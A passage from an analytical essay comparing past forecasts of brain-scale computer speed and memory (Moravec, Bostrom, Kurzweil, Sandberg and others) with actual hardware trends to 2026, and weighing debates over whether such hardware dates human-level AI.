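| Supercomputer | 2008 | 2008 |
| Prototype with one shared memory | | 2017 |
| Single AI chip | 2022 | Not yet: 350 times too small |
| Workstation with graphics or AI chips | 2022 | Not yet: 134 times too small |
| Workstation with an ordinary processor | Not yet: 3,100 times too slow | Not yet: 25 to 780 times too small |

The 2022 dates are based on 16-bit operations in matrix units. For ordinary processors, the table gives 2055 because it starts from a workstation's speed rounded up to 10^9 operations a second. Starting from the measured speed of a Pentium Pro gives 2060. The memory rates of 107 and 14 are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make those two dates three to five years earlier.

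### Speed before memory

At every growth rate measured after 1997, chips would not have reached 10^15 operations a second until the 2030s or later, but they did so in 2022. Going from 10^9 to 10^15 in 25 years requires 250-fold growth per decade, more than twice the long-run rate before 1997. The measured rates are much lower because each follows one kind of hardware, such as desktop processors or graphics processors, while most of the extra speed came from switching between kinds.

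The DGX Station, a deskside computer for AI work that went on sale in 2026, is short of memory rather than speed, the opposite of what Witham forecast. It has 748 gigabytes of memory and does up to 2 × 10^16 operations a second, according to NVIDIA. TechRadar's *Nvidia GB300 DGX station desktop PC goes on sale for almost $91,100* gives the price of one version as nearly $93,000 before tax and says the top speed is for 4-bit numbers. The machine should do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, if its processor matches other Blackwell Ultra chips. That is two and a half times the brain-scale speed, with 1/134 of the brain-scale memory. At Witham's rates, a workstation of late 2026 would have had 500 times the memory it needed and less than a thousandth of the speed. Only 252 of the 748 gigabytes are high-bandwidth memory, and the rest is slower DRAM attached to the CPU.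 NVIDIA originally planned 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and cut the amount shortly before launch, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available at Last*. ServeTheHome thinks the company is using up partly defective processors.

A buyer who wants more memory can get it with an ordinary processor. Intel's Xeon 600 workstation chips support up to 4 terabytes of DRAM, twice as much as AMD's Threadripper Pro, according to TechRadar's *Intel is finally back in the desktop workstation game*. That is a twenty-fifth of the brain-scale figure. The Biggish's *Intel's 86-core Xeon 600 workstation chips launch as DDR5 prices triple* reports that a terabyte cost roughly $28,000 in early 2026, so 4 terabytes would cost more than $100,000.

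The only memory date that matches the forecast is 2017, the date of a prototype that HPE (2017) called the world's largest single-memory computer. It had 160 terabytes across 40 nodes (Feldman, 2017, *HPE Unveils New Prototype of Memory-Driven Computer*), so each node had only 4 terabytes, as much as the largest workstation of 2026.

Supercomputers have already become a million times faster. On LINPACK, China's LineShine is about 1.5 million times as fast as the leading machine of December 1997. Growth has slowed since Roadrunner in 2008, from about 500-fold per decade to about 70-fold.

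LineShine also gives a good idea of how fast a general-purpose processor can be, because it has no graphics processors or other accelerators. It has 13,789,440 cores, with 304 in each processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), so it has 45,360 processors. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts No. 1* (2026) gives the machine's theoretical peak as 2.736 × 10^18 operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, or 6 × 10^13 for each processor. That is about a seventeenth of the brain-scale speed, on a much stricter test than the one that AI chips passed in 2022. At the growth rate of desktop processors' peak speed, 28-fold per decade, a single general-purpose processor would reach the brain-scale speed in about 2035.

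### Where the errors came from

Witham's date for speed was 35 years too late for a single chip. At tenfold growth per decade, a machine ten times faster than forecast is ten years early, so we can divide the 35 years among the causes. The first three rows below follow from growth rates and speeds already given. The split between the fourth and fifth is a guess.

| Cause | Effect on the speed date |
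|---|---|
| Past growth was 118-fold per decade, not tenfold | 27 years earlier |
| Growth of ordinary processors then slowed to 11-fold | 26 years later |
| The 1997 workstation was slower than 10^9 | 5 years later |
| Graphics chips, matrix units and 16-bit numbers replaced ordinary instructions | 36 years earlier |
| Buyers spent more on each machine | 3 years earlier |
| Total | 35 years earlier |

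The first two errors almost cancel because Witham underestimated how fast computers had been improving, and ordinary processors then slowed to about the rate he had assumed. If we instead use the growth rate of leading processors before 1997, 29-fold per decade, the two errors shrink to 12 and 11 years and still nearly cancel. The forecast for ordinary processors came out well by luck, since nothing in the 1997 email suggests that Witham expected a slowdown.

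The switch from desktop processors to AI chips therefore accounts for about as many years as the whole error. A desktop processor of 2022 was roughly 8,000 times slower than an AI chip, counting ordinary instructions for the processor and 16-bit matrix operations for the AI chip. The 2022 date is valid only if that comparison is.

Higher spending did little to bring forward the date for a single chip. At the start of 2023, AI chips with brain-scale speed cost about $29,000. If a good workstation cost $10,000 in 1997, or about $18,000 in 2022 money, the buyer of a complete AI machine paid perhaps twice as much. A PC with four gaming cards would have cost no more than the old workstation, and in that case higher spending contributed nothing.

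The supercomputer Roadrunner reached 10^15 operations a second about 50 years before Witham's date for a workstation, mostly because it cost roughly 9,000 times as much. At tenfold growth per decade, a factor of 9,000 takes about 40 years. Faster processors account for the other ten years.

Both errors in the memory forecast made it too high. A thousandfold increase per decade would have given a workstation 5 × 10^16 bytes by the end of 2026, but a well-equipped one has 1.28 × 10^11, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 390,000. Assuming thousandfold growth when the past rate was 107-fold per decade accounts for a factor of about 650, and the slowdown to 12-fold per decade after 1997 accounts for the remaining factor of 600. No new kind of machine made up for the shortfall. AI chips have much faster memory than desktop processors, but NVIDIA's newest has only a little more than twice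 as much as a well-equipped workstation. Spending more helps a little, since the largest Xeon 600 workstation has 31 times as much memory as a typical one.

### How other forecasts turned out

Forecasts for supercomputers have generally been more accurate than forecasts for cheap machines, because a supercomputer's builders can make up for slow progress in chips by buying more chips. In the table, "open" means the forecast date has not arrived.

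| Forecast | Brain (operations a second) | Growth per decade | Machine | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 | 1,000 | $1 million | About 1988 | By 2003 |
| Moravec, 1989 | 10^13 | 32 | Supercomputer | About 2010 | Early 2000s |
| Moravec, 1989 | 10^13 | 32 | Personal computer | About 2029 | About 2017, with a graphics card |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 1,000 | $1,000 | 2020s | About 2026 for chips; memory far short |
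| Bostrom, low | 10^14 | 100–1,000 | Supercomputer | 2004–08 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, high | 10^17 | 100–1,000 | Supercomputer | 2015–24 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2000 | 2 × 10^16 | 1,000 | $1,000 | About 2020 | 230 times too expensive in 2025 |
| Bell and Gray, 1997 | 10^15 | 100 | Wearable computer | 2047 | Open |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, commodity | 10^15 | 37 | $1 million | 2023 | Several years early |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, supercomputer | 10^15 | 500 | $1 million | 2008 | 2008, but for $100 million |

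#### Moravec's successive dates

In 1978 Moravec based his forecast on the price of a small computer. A processor called the LSI-11 cost under $500 in large quantities, and 32 kilobytes of memory cost another $500. Together they made a computer somewhat less powerful than a KA-10. He estimated that a million of these computers would match a brain. A million dollars bought only a thousand, so prices had to fall by a factor of 1,000 for that sum to buy enough. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors reached a mass market, and tenfold in the next five.

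The mass market arrived, but prices did not fall nearly as fast as forecast. By Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar grew only about ninefold between 1975 and 1985. In his 2004 review of his own forecasts, Moravec mentioned a cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes at Virginia Tech that did more than 10^13 operations a second for about $6 million. At that price, 10^12 operations a second cost about $600,000. The university assembled the cluster in 2003, so the 1978 target had been met by then, and possibly a few years earlier, which makes the forecast 10 to 15 years too early.

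Another of Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s was much more accurate. Moravec recalls thinking at the end of that decade that a supercomputer could reach the necessary 10^12 operations a second in about 20 years if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. The fastest machine in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12. Bostrom noted that the US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million to test and develop its nuclear weapons.

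Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, raised his earlier estimate of the brain's computing power. He took the brain to be equivalent to 10,000 retinas, a compromise between its 1,000 times as many neurons and its 100,000 times larger volume. That gave 10^13 operations a second, which he estimated was a million times the power of a typical desk computer. Computing per dollar had grown a thousandfold every twenty years, and he projected that trend forward. Growth then sped up, and supercomputers reached his estimate most of a decade before the date he projected.

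Whether Moravec's date for a personal computer holds depends on the processor and the measure of speed. A graphics card could do 10^13 operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic by about 2017. The sixteen-core desktop processor of 2026 has a peak of half that. At their past growth rate, desktop processors would reach 10^13 in about 2028, almost exactly when he expected. Measured in ordinary instructions per second, they would reach it in about 2041.

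In his 1998 forecast, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's speed to 10^14 operations per second and set the target price at $1,000. He wrote that supercomputers would be fast enough within a decade, but that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. Supercomputers passed 10^14 in 2005. At the end of 2025, AI chips with that speed in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $1,100, very close to his target. But he also wanted 10^14 bytes of memory, and $1,000 bought about 80 gigabytes in August 2026, less than a thousandth of that. By 2004 he had moved the date to about 2030, slightly later than the "2020s" he gave in 1998.

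#### Bostrom and Kurzweil

Bostrom's predictions have the best record in the table. He gave a low and a high figure for the brain, doubling times of 12 and 18 months, and a range of dates for each figure. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the low figure, 10^14, in 2005, and IBM's Summit passed the high figure, 10^17, in 2018, both inside his ranges. Growth from 1997 to those two dates corresponds to doubling times of about 14 and 15 months. His ranges were wide, spanning nine years for the high figure, and slightly later than his assumptions imply. At his doubling times, growth from 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997 would reach 10^17 between 2013 and 2022, but he gave 2015 to 2024.

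In a 2000 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM expected its Blue Gene project to exceed 10^15 operations a second by around 2005. That forecast was less accurate than his own extrapolation. Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005, about a quarter of the target, and in 2008 Roadrunner became the first computer to pass 10^15.

He was less accurate about who would own the machines. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years after the first suitable supercomputer was built to get one. AI companies now have much bigger computers than the national laboratories do. According to Tom's Hardware, LineShine is 3.6 times as fast with lower-precision numbers as in 64-bit arithmetic. That works out to about 8 × 10^18 operations a second, and the Colossus 2 data centre can do nearly 200 times as many.

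The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a bolder forecast in Partisan Review (2000). He estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 10^14 connections each performing 200, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2020. He expected the same sum to buy the equivalent of a thousand brains by 2030 and ten billion by 2050. Computing power per dollar would have to grow a thousandfold in the 2020s and about 3,000-fold in each of the next two decades.

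At the end of 2025, chips that could do 2 × 10^16 calculations a second cost about $230,000, counting 16-bit operations. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, they would cost $1,000 in about 2039. Kurzweil equated that speed with "twenty million MIPs", but it is twenty billion. This error could make his forecast seem more accurate than it was, because $1,000 bought twenty million MIPS, or 2 × 10^13 calculations a second, in the early 2020s.

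#### Bell and Gray's fifty-year forecast

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, a chapter in a book about the next fifty years of computing, Bell and Gray (1997) wrote that computers could match the brain's speed and memory by 2047 and might be small enough to wear. They used a 1996 estimate by the engineer Peter Cochrane of 10^15 operations a second and 10 terabytes. Their own growth rate for speed, storage and networks, 60% a year, which they rounded to a hundredfold per decade, implies much earlier dates. Starting from the 1997 workstation, computers would reach the brain's speed in 2027 and its memory in 2022. Bell and Gray seem to have chosen 2047 because the book looked fifty years ahead, and they thought a 100,000-fold improvement by then was a safe minimum.

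The extra caution is appropriate for memory because its growth slowed in the 2010s. Ten terabytes is 78 times the memory of a workstation with 128 gigabytes. Workstations would reach 10 terabytes in 2044 if memory grew 12-fold per decade, or in 2053 if it grew at the 2010s rate.

Bell and Gray also repeated the semiconductor industry's forecasts for 2010. The industry expected an ordinary computer to run 15 billion instructions a second and use memory chips of 8 gigabytes each. A four-core processor at 3 GHz reaches that speed with 1.25 instructions per core per cycle, so the processors of 2010 were fast enough. But the 32-gigabit memory chip that Samsung announced in 2023 holds 4 gigabytes, half the forecast for 2010.

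#### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom gave two dates for each level of brain simulation, one based on the price of ordinary computers and one based on supercomputers. They listed both for a budget of $1 million, but the supercomputer dates apply to a budget of about $100 million. Those dates start with 10^15 operations a second in 2008, when the supercomputer Roadrunner reached that speed, and they estimated that Roadrunner cost around $100 million. Their formula for supercomputer prices gives only 10^13 operations a second for $1 million in that year.

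At that growth rate, tenfold every 3.7 years, a factor of 100 takes 7.4 years. The first date should therefore be 2015, not 2008, and the date for simulating individual neurons, at 10^18 operations a second, should be 2026, not 2019. The corrected formula was fairly accurate for a few years. The American supercomputer Titan, finished in 2012 for $97 million, did about 180 million operations a second per dollar on LINPACK, and the formula gives roughly 200 million.

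It has since become too optimistic. At the end of 2025, enough AI chips to perform 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $11 million. At the recent rate, their price would fall to $1 million in about 2032. That is six years after the corrected date and ten years before 2042, the roadmap's date for ordinary computers.

The roadmap's forecast for memory was less accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years, and expected that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8 petabytes needed to simulate a brain's individual neurons. That much DRAM cost about $12.6 million in April 2025, at the lowest price in McCallum's list, and around $100 million by August 2026. A million dollars bought about 90 terabytes in November 2008, soon after the roadmap appeared, and about 80 terabytes in August 2026.

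*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated 100,000 random scenarios instead of assuming a single growth rate. In each one, computing per dollar follows an S-shaped curve fitted to past data, and a project has between $1 million and $1 billion to spend on hardware. The project also needs a brain scan and enough neuroscience to interpret it. Among the scenarios that succeed, half succeed by 2064 and 2.4% before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to arrive in 56% of cases.

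The results depend heavily on the dataset. Hardware never becomes good enough in 20% of scenarios with the main dataset, and in 51% with Nordhaus's. Sandberg advised treating the predictions with great caution, since many of the inputs were his own guesses. He left memory out of the model because he thought computers would very likely have enough storage many years before they had enough speed, but AI hardware since then has reached enough speed before enough memory.

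### What remains after December 2026

How much longer memory will take to close the gap depends on which machine is used as the workstation. The table applies three growth rates to three machines. The first rate is the growth in DRAM per dollar from 2010 to 2018, equivalent to about tenfold in 14 years. The second is the growth of a workstation's memory since 1997, and the third is the rate from before 1997.

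| Workstation in late 2026 | Times too small | At 5.2 per decade | At 12 per decade | At 100 per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well equipped, 128 gigabytes | 780 | 2067 | 2053 | 2041 |
| DGX Station, 748 gigabytes | 134 | 2056 | 2046 | 2037 |
| Largest Xeon 600, 4 terabytes | 25 | 2046 | 2039 | 2033 |

The gap takes from 7 to about 40 years to close, depending on the trend. The dates in the last column look unlikely, because DRAM capacity has not grown a hundredfold per decade since the 1990s. Chip capacity now grows about fourfold per decade, and at that pace a typical workstation would not close the gap until about 2075. The middle column is probably too optimistic, because it includes the rapid growth of the late 1990s and 2000s. The slowest rate in the table is the most realistic unless manufacturers find a new way to build memory cells.

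If the current shortage ended and prices returned to their April 2025 level, a dollar would buy roughly eight times as much DRAM, equal to 12 or 13 years of growth at the slow rate. This would be a one-time gain, and the brain-scale amount of DRAM would still cost $157,000, about 16 times a $10,000 budget.

A lasting return to faster growth would probably require DRAM cells that manufacturers can build in many layers on one chip, as they do with flash. Plenty of money is available for this, since memory now accounts for most of the cost of an AI chip's components. Moravec argued in 1998 that money usually solves such problems. He recalled that in the mid-1970s engineers had predicted in many articles that progress would end as chip features approached 3 micrometres. Instead it sped up, as companies moved ideas out of their laboratories as soon as the old methods ran out. New warnings appeared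 in articles in 1996 that electronics might have only a decade of progress left, and Moravec expected them to be wrong too.

Those warnings were well timed, since clock rates stalled by about 2005 and DRAM progress slowed around 2010. The devices that Moravec thought might take over, such as single-electron transistors and quantum dots, have not replaced ordinary transistors in computers. Spending on graphics processors and low-precision arithmetic did get around the limit on speed, by using the same transistors differently. Memory has less room for such gains, because a byte takes eight cells whatever the program does with it.

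A program can still be made to use less memory, and at the slow rate each tenfold reduction closes the gap 14 years sooner. But if a simulation needs the 8 petabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for individual neurons, workstation memory would not reach that size until about 2073, even starting from the largest Xeon 600 machine.

Witham's shortcut of using many machines now works better for memory than for speed. Twenty-five of the largest Xeon 600 workstations could hold 10^14 bytes today, with about $2.8 million of DRAM at early 2026 prices. Holding the same amount would take 134 DGX Stations, which would cost $12.4 million and together have more than 300 times brain-scale speed.

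## Whether brain-scale hardware dates human-level AI

Supercomputers passed the brain-scale speed in 2008 and single AI chips passed it in 2022, but neither could then do everything a person can. People had worked out these dates because they expected human-level AI to arrive at about the same time as the hardware. Moravec argued for that link in May 1976. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote a sceptical reply within three weeks.

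### Moravec's case for faster computers

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) called the million-fold shortage of computing power "a major distorting influence" on AI research. In the 1978 version of the essay, he gave the example of a program he was writing to steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, so one test took hours. Some ideas, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, were easy to program and almost certain to work, but they would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, and each test would have taken days or weeks.

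Moravec thought weak hardware forced researchers to spend their time looking for efficient methods that might not exist. He compared this to designing the best possible aeroplane from first principles before anyone had flown. He wrote that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the wings afterwards. He also doubted that intelligence was very hard to design, since evolution had produced it separately in octopuses, birds and mammals.

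In 1998 Moravec reported further evidence that 1 MIPS was enough for a vision program to follow a white line, 10 MIPS for complex patches of grey and 100 MIPS for a road. Programs for reading printed text worked well with about 10 MIPS, using rules written by people. Past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. To reach world-champion level, chess programs had needed a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine.

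In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that these were all fields that obviously needed a lot of calculation. Many AI researchers had avoided them for that reason and worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Moravec had not shown that faster machines would help with those problems. Hanson also asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

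Moravec answered with a simple model in which the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with 100 MIPS each would wait 20 years for the 10^8 MIPS of a human brain. Firing all but ten would pay for fast enough machines in 14 years, but he doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error in that time. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers. He claimed only that computing power was "the pacing factor" under current circumstances, which is much weaker than claiming that AI arrives when the hardware does. Hanson pointed out that the model also needed the number of trials and the cost of each one, and Moravec had neither figure.

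### McCarthy's objections

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times the increase Moravec wanted. He thought the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase". These views are consistent because McCarthy thought the missing part was the right program, and a faster computer might help people find it sooner.

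Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that computers were too slow to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued from Moravec's own figures. By those figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the human visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he had known a method for human-level vision, he could have run it slowly on a single picture and shown that it worked.

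This is a strong argument against the claim that the methods were known. It is a weaker argument against Moravec's complaint about slow research, because a programmer has to try many versions before finding one that works, and if each picture takes 44 hours, that could take a whole career.

Moravec later granted part of McCarthy's case. In *Ripples and Puddles* he wrote that existing hardware might plausibly be enough for reasoning, but that the idea was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", and McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". When a program needed a huge amount of computation to match people, he took it as a sign that its designers did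 not understand the task.

One of McCarthy's examples was the board game Go, which programs still played very badly. He expected them to improve once researchers understood how people divide a position into parts. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, but it used neural networks that had learned from millions of positions, on far more hardware than earlier programs had used. This took new ideas, as McCarthy expected, but they were ideas for making good use of a lot of computation.

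### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, criticised this approach in 2021. He argued that AI becomes possible when the available computing power reaches the amount needed to build it, and that this amount falls as researchers learn more. In his view, people could extrapolate the growth in available computing power, but not the growth in knowledge or the resulting fall in the amount needed.

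In his view, the brain shows how much computing evolution's design uses but reveals little about any other design. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The analogy is a little unfair, since a computer's speed limits which programs it can usefully run and its wattage does not. But it shows that matching the brain on one measure is not enough to match its abilities.

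His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's study of the brain. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She used several biological quantities, or anchors, as rough guides to how much computing the training would take, and gave more weight to those she found more plausible. The anchors ranged from estimates based on a single human brain to the computing done by every nervous system in evolutionary history. Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, puts her estimate at a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

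In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky defended Cotra's report as a way to set limits on the date of human-level AI. He argued that if companies can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force in some year, somebody will probably have done it by then or found a cheaper way. Cotra did not assume that today's methods would be the ones to produce human-level AI. She expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when a shortage of data or testing might delay progress, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when someone would probably have found a different method.

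The argument works only if a big enough network would succeed, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He guessed that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would stop improving at about the level of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to the existing design, with decades of further work, was a strong contender to succeed. They also disagreed about Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky treated it as a failure of method, while Karnofsky thought a date between 2010 and 2020 was impressive for a time when most people assumed that nothing of the kind was close.

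### Running a model and training one

Witham and Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a brain-sized system that already works. A modern AI model must first learn, which takes far more computing. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that act roughly like synapse strengths. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training also requires calculating how to adjust every parameter, which adds about four more operations per parameter for each token.

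> Running: 2 × parameters for each token
>
> Training: 6 × parameters × number of tokens in the training text

Meta published the details of Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 50 tokens a second, which is several times faster than people speak, the totals are

> Running: 2 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 50 = 4 × 10^13 operations a second
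>
> Training: 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

A computer with the brain-scale speed could run about 25 copies of this model at once but would need 1,200 years to train it. Meta trained it within months on about 16,000 H100 processors, while eight of them can run it at 8-bit precision. Moravec predicted this arrangement in 1998, when he expected factories to train robot programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into each robot.

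A brain working at 10^15 operations a second does about 10^24 operations in 30 years. If that were enough to train a human-level system, AI should have reached human level in the early 2020s. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, and Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since then, or about 10,000-fold in total. They now use around 10^27 operations, about 1,000 times what the brain does in 30 years.

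Training a network as large as the brain would take even more computation. Suppose it has 10^14 parameters, one for each byte of the brain-scale memory, and learns from 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^15, or 1.2 × 10^30 operations, about a thousand times more than the largest runs so far. A machine that can run such a network in real time would need almost 40 million years to train it. This training requirement is the main reason Cotra's dates were so much later than Moravec's.

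### Current models beside the brain-scale figures

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so the table uses two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Both are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

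| | Brain-scale figures | Llama 3.1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, at one byte per parameter | 10^14 bytes | 4 × 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Operations a second, at 50 tokens a second | 10^15 | 4 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Operations to learn | 10^24 in 30 years | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |

Kimi K2 runs at about a three-hundredth of the brain-scale speed and uses a hundredth of the memory. These figures leave out the computation for looking back over earlier text, which becomes significant in long documents. The leading companies' models may be much larger. But to reach the brain-scale speed at 50 tokens a second, a model would have to use 10 trillion parameters for every token, 25 times as many as Llama 3.1.

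Models like these can already do much skilled work. In February, Alexander (2026) wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and had almost reached tasks that take a day. By the end of the year, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year.

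So a program can do much of what a person does at a keyboard with far less computing than the brain-scale figures suggest. The figures may still be right for the brain as a whole, which also controls a body, interprets what it sees and keeps learning throughout life. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model on one hard problem, which together use much more than 10^15 operations a second.

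### What the record supports

Moravec's central claim, that AI improves as researchers get more computing power, has held up well. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, recalls spending months designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021 a simpler system beat them because its makers had used far more computing to train it. But the trend in hardware prices is a poor guide to how fast AI improves, because most of the extra computing came from bigger budgets. The table combines Epoch AI's figures for computing and cost with the rate of algorithmic improvement that Alexander reports.

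| Source of growth in training | Growth per year | Growth per decade, if it continued |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 1.49 | 54 |
| More spending on each training run | 3.5 | 280,000 |
| Algorithms that need less computing | 3 | 59,000 |

Cheaper computing accounts for only about a seventh of this growth, measured in orders of magnitude, so someone who had predicted the price of computing perfectly would still have missed most of it. Higher spending accounts for almost half, and spending cannot keep growing this fast for a decade.

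Better algorithms account for the other two-fifths, which supports McCarthy's view that AI needed new ideas as well as speed. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), which quotes Albanie at length, likewise says that computing is necessary but not sufficient. McCarthy's remark that the shortest path might include a million-fold increase now looks very good, and if anything too cautious. His belief that the computers of 1976 were fast enough has no support so far. At a million operations a second, a KA-10 would take about 18 hours to produce one token from Kimi K2, and the model would need almost a million times the machine's memory. Training would take nearly 100 billion years. Someone may yet find a program that needs much less, but nobody has come close to fitting such a program into a megabyte.

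Moravec was also right in his exchange with Hanson that McCarthy's school had underestimated how much unconscious knowledge intelligence requires. He said it would take "Teraops as well as Terabytes", meaning trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes, which is almost exactly what Kimi K2 uses. But he expected commercial robots to gain this knowledge from experience of the physical world, whereas language models got most of theirs from text.

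The errors in Cotra's forecast support part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Alexander reports that she came close on spending and on the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when they actually improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress because she thought a broader task would be harder to improve on, and said that she had spent less time on this number than on any other. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this underestimate led her to predict that the effective computing behind AI would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Alexander describes human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020. Closing that gap takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and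 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Yudkowsky had said that nobody could graph knowledge, and the estimate of knowledge was the one that turned out to be wrong. He was wrong, though, to expect the method to fail completely. Correcting the growth rates in a later version of Cotra's model moves its date to 2030, much closer to what forecasters now expect. Models have also improved far beyond GPT-4 while remaining large neural networks that learn by gradual adjustment.

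It is less clear whether training models to reason counts as the kind of new method that Yudkowsky predicted. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that it does, because it lets a model improve by doing more computing while it answers, which Cotra's calculation left out. Alexander thinks the change was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The critic's objection to the anchors is stronger. More than 90% of the computing in Cotra's evolutionary estimate comes from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build an AI. Averaging that estimate with more sensible ones makes the final range look better founded than it is.

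Karnofsky's defence is harder to test, because a soft upper limit fails only if human-level AI arrives late. It is also little help in estimating how early AI might arrive, which is where Cotra's forecast was most wrong.

The date for brain-scale memory has turned out to matter least for AI. A workstation may not have 10^14 bytes of memory until the 2050s or later, but Kimi K2 needs only about half a terabyte at 4-bit precision, which already fits on a DGX Station. People who want to simulate a brain synapse by synapse would still have to wait for the larger memory.
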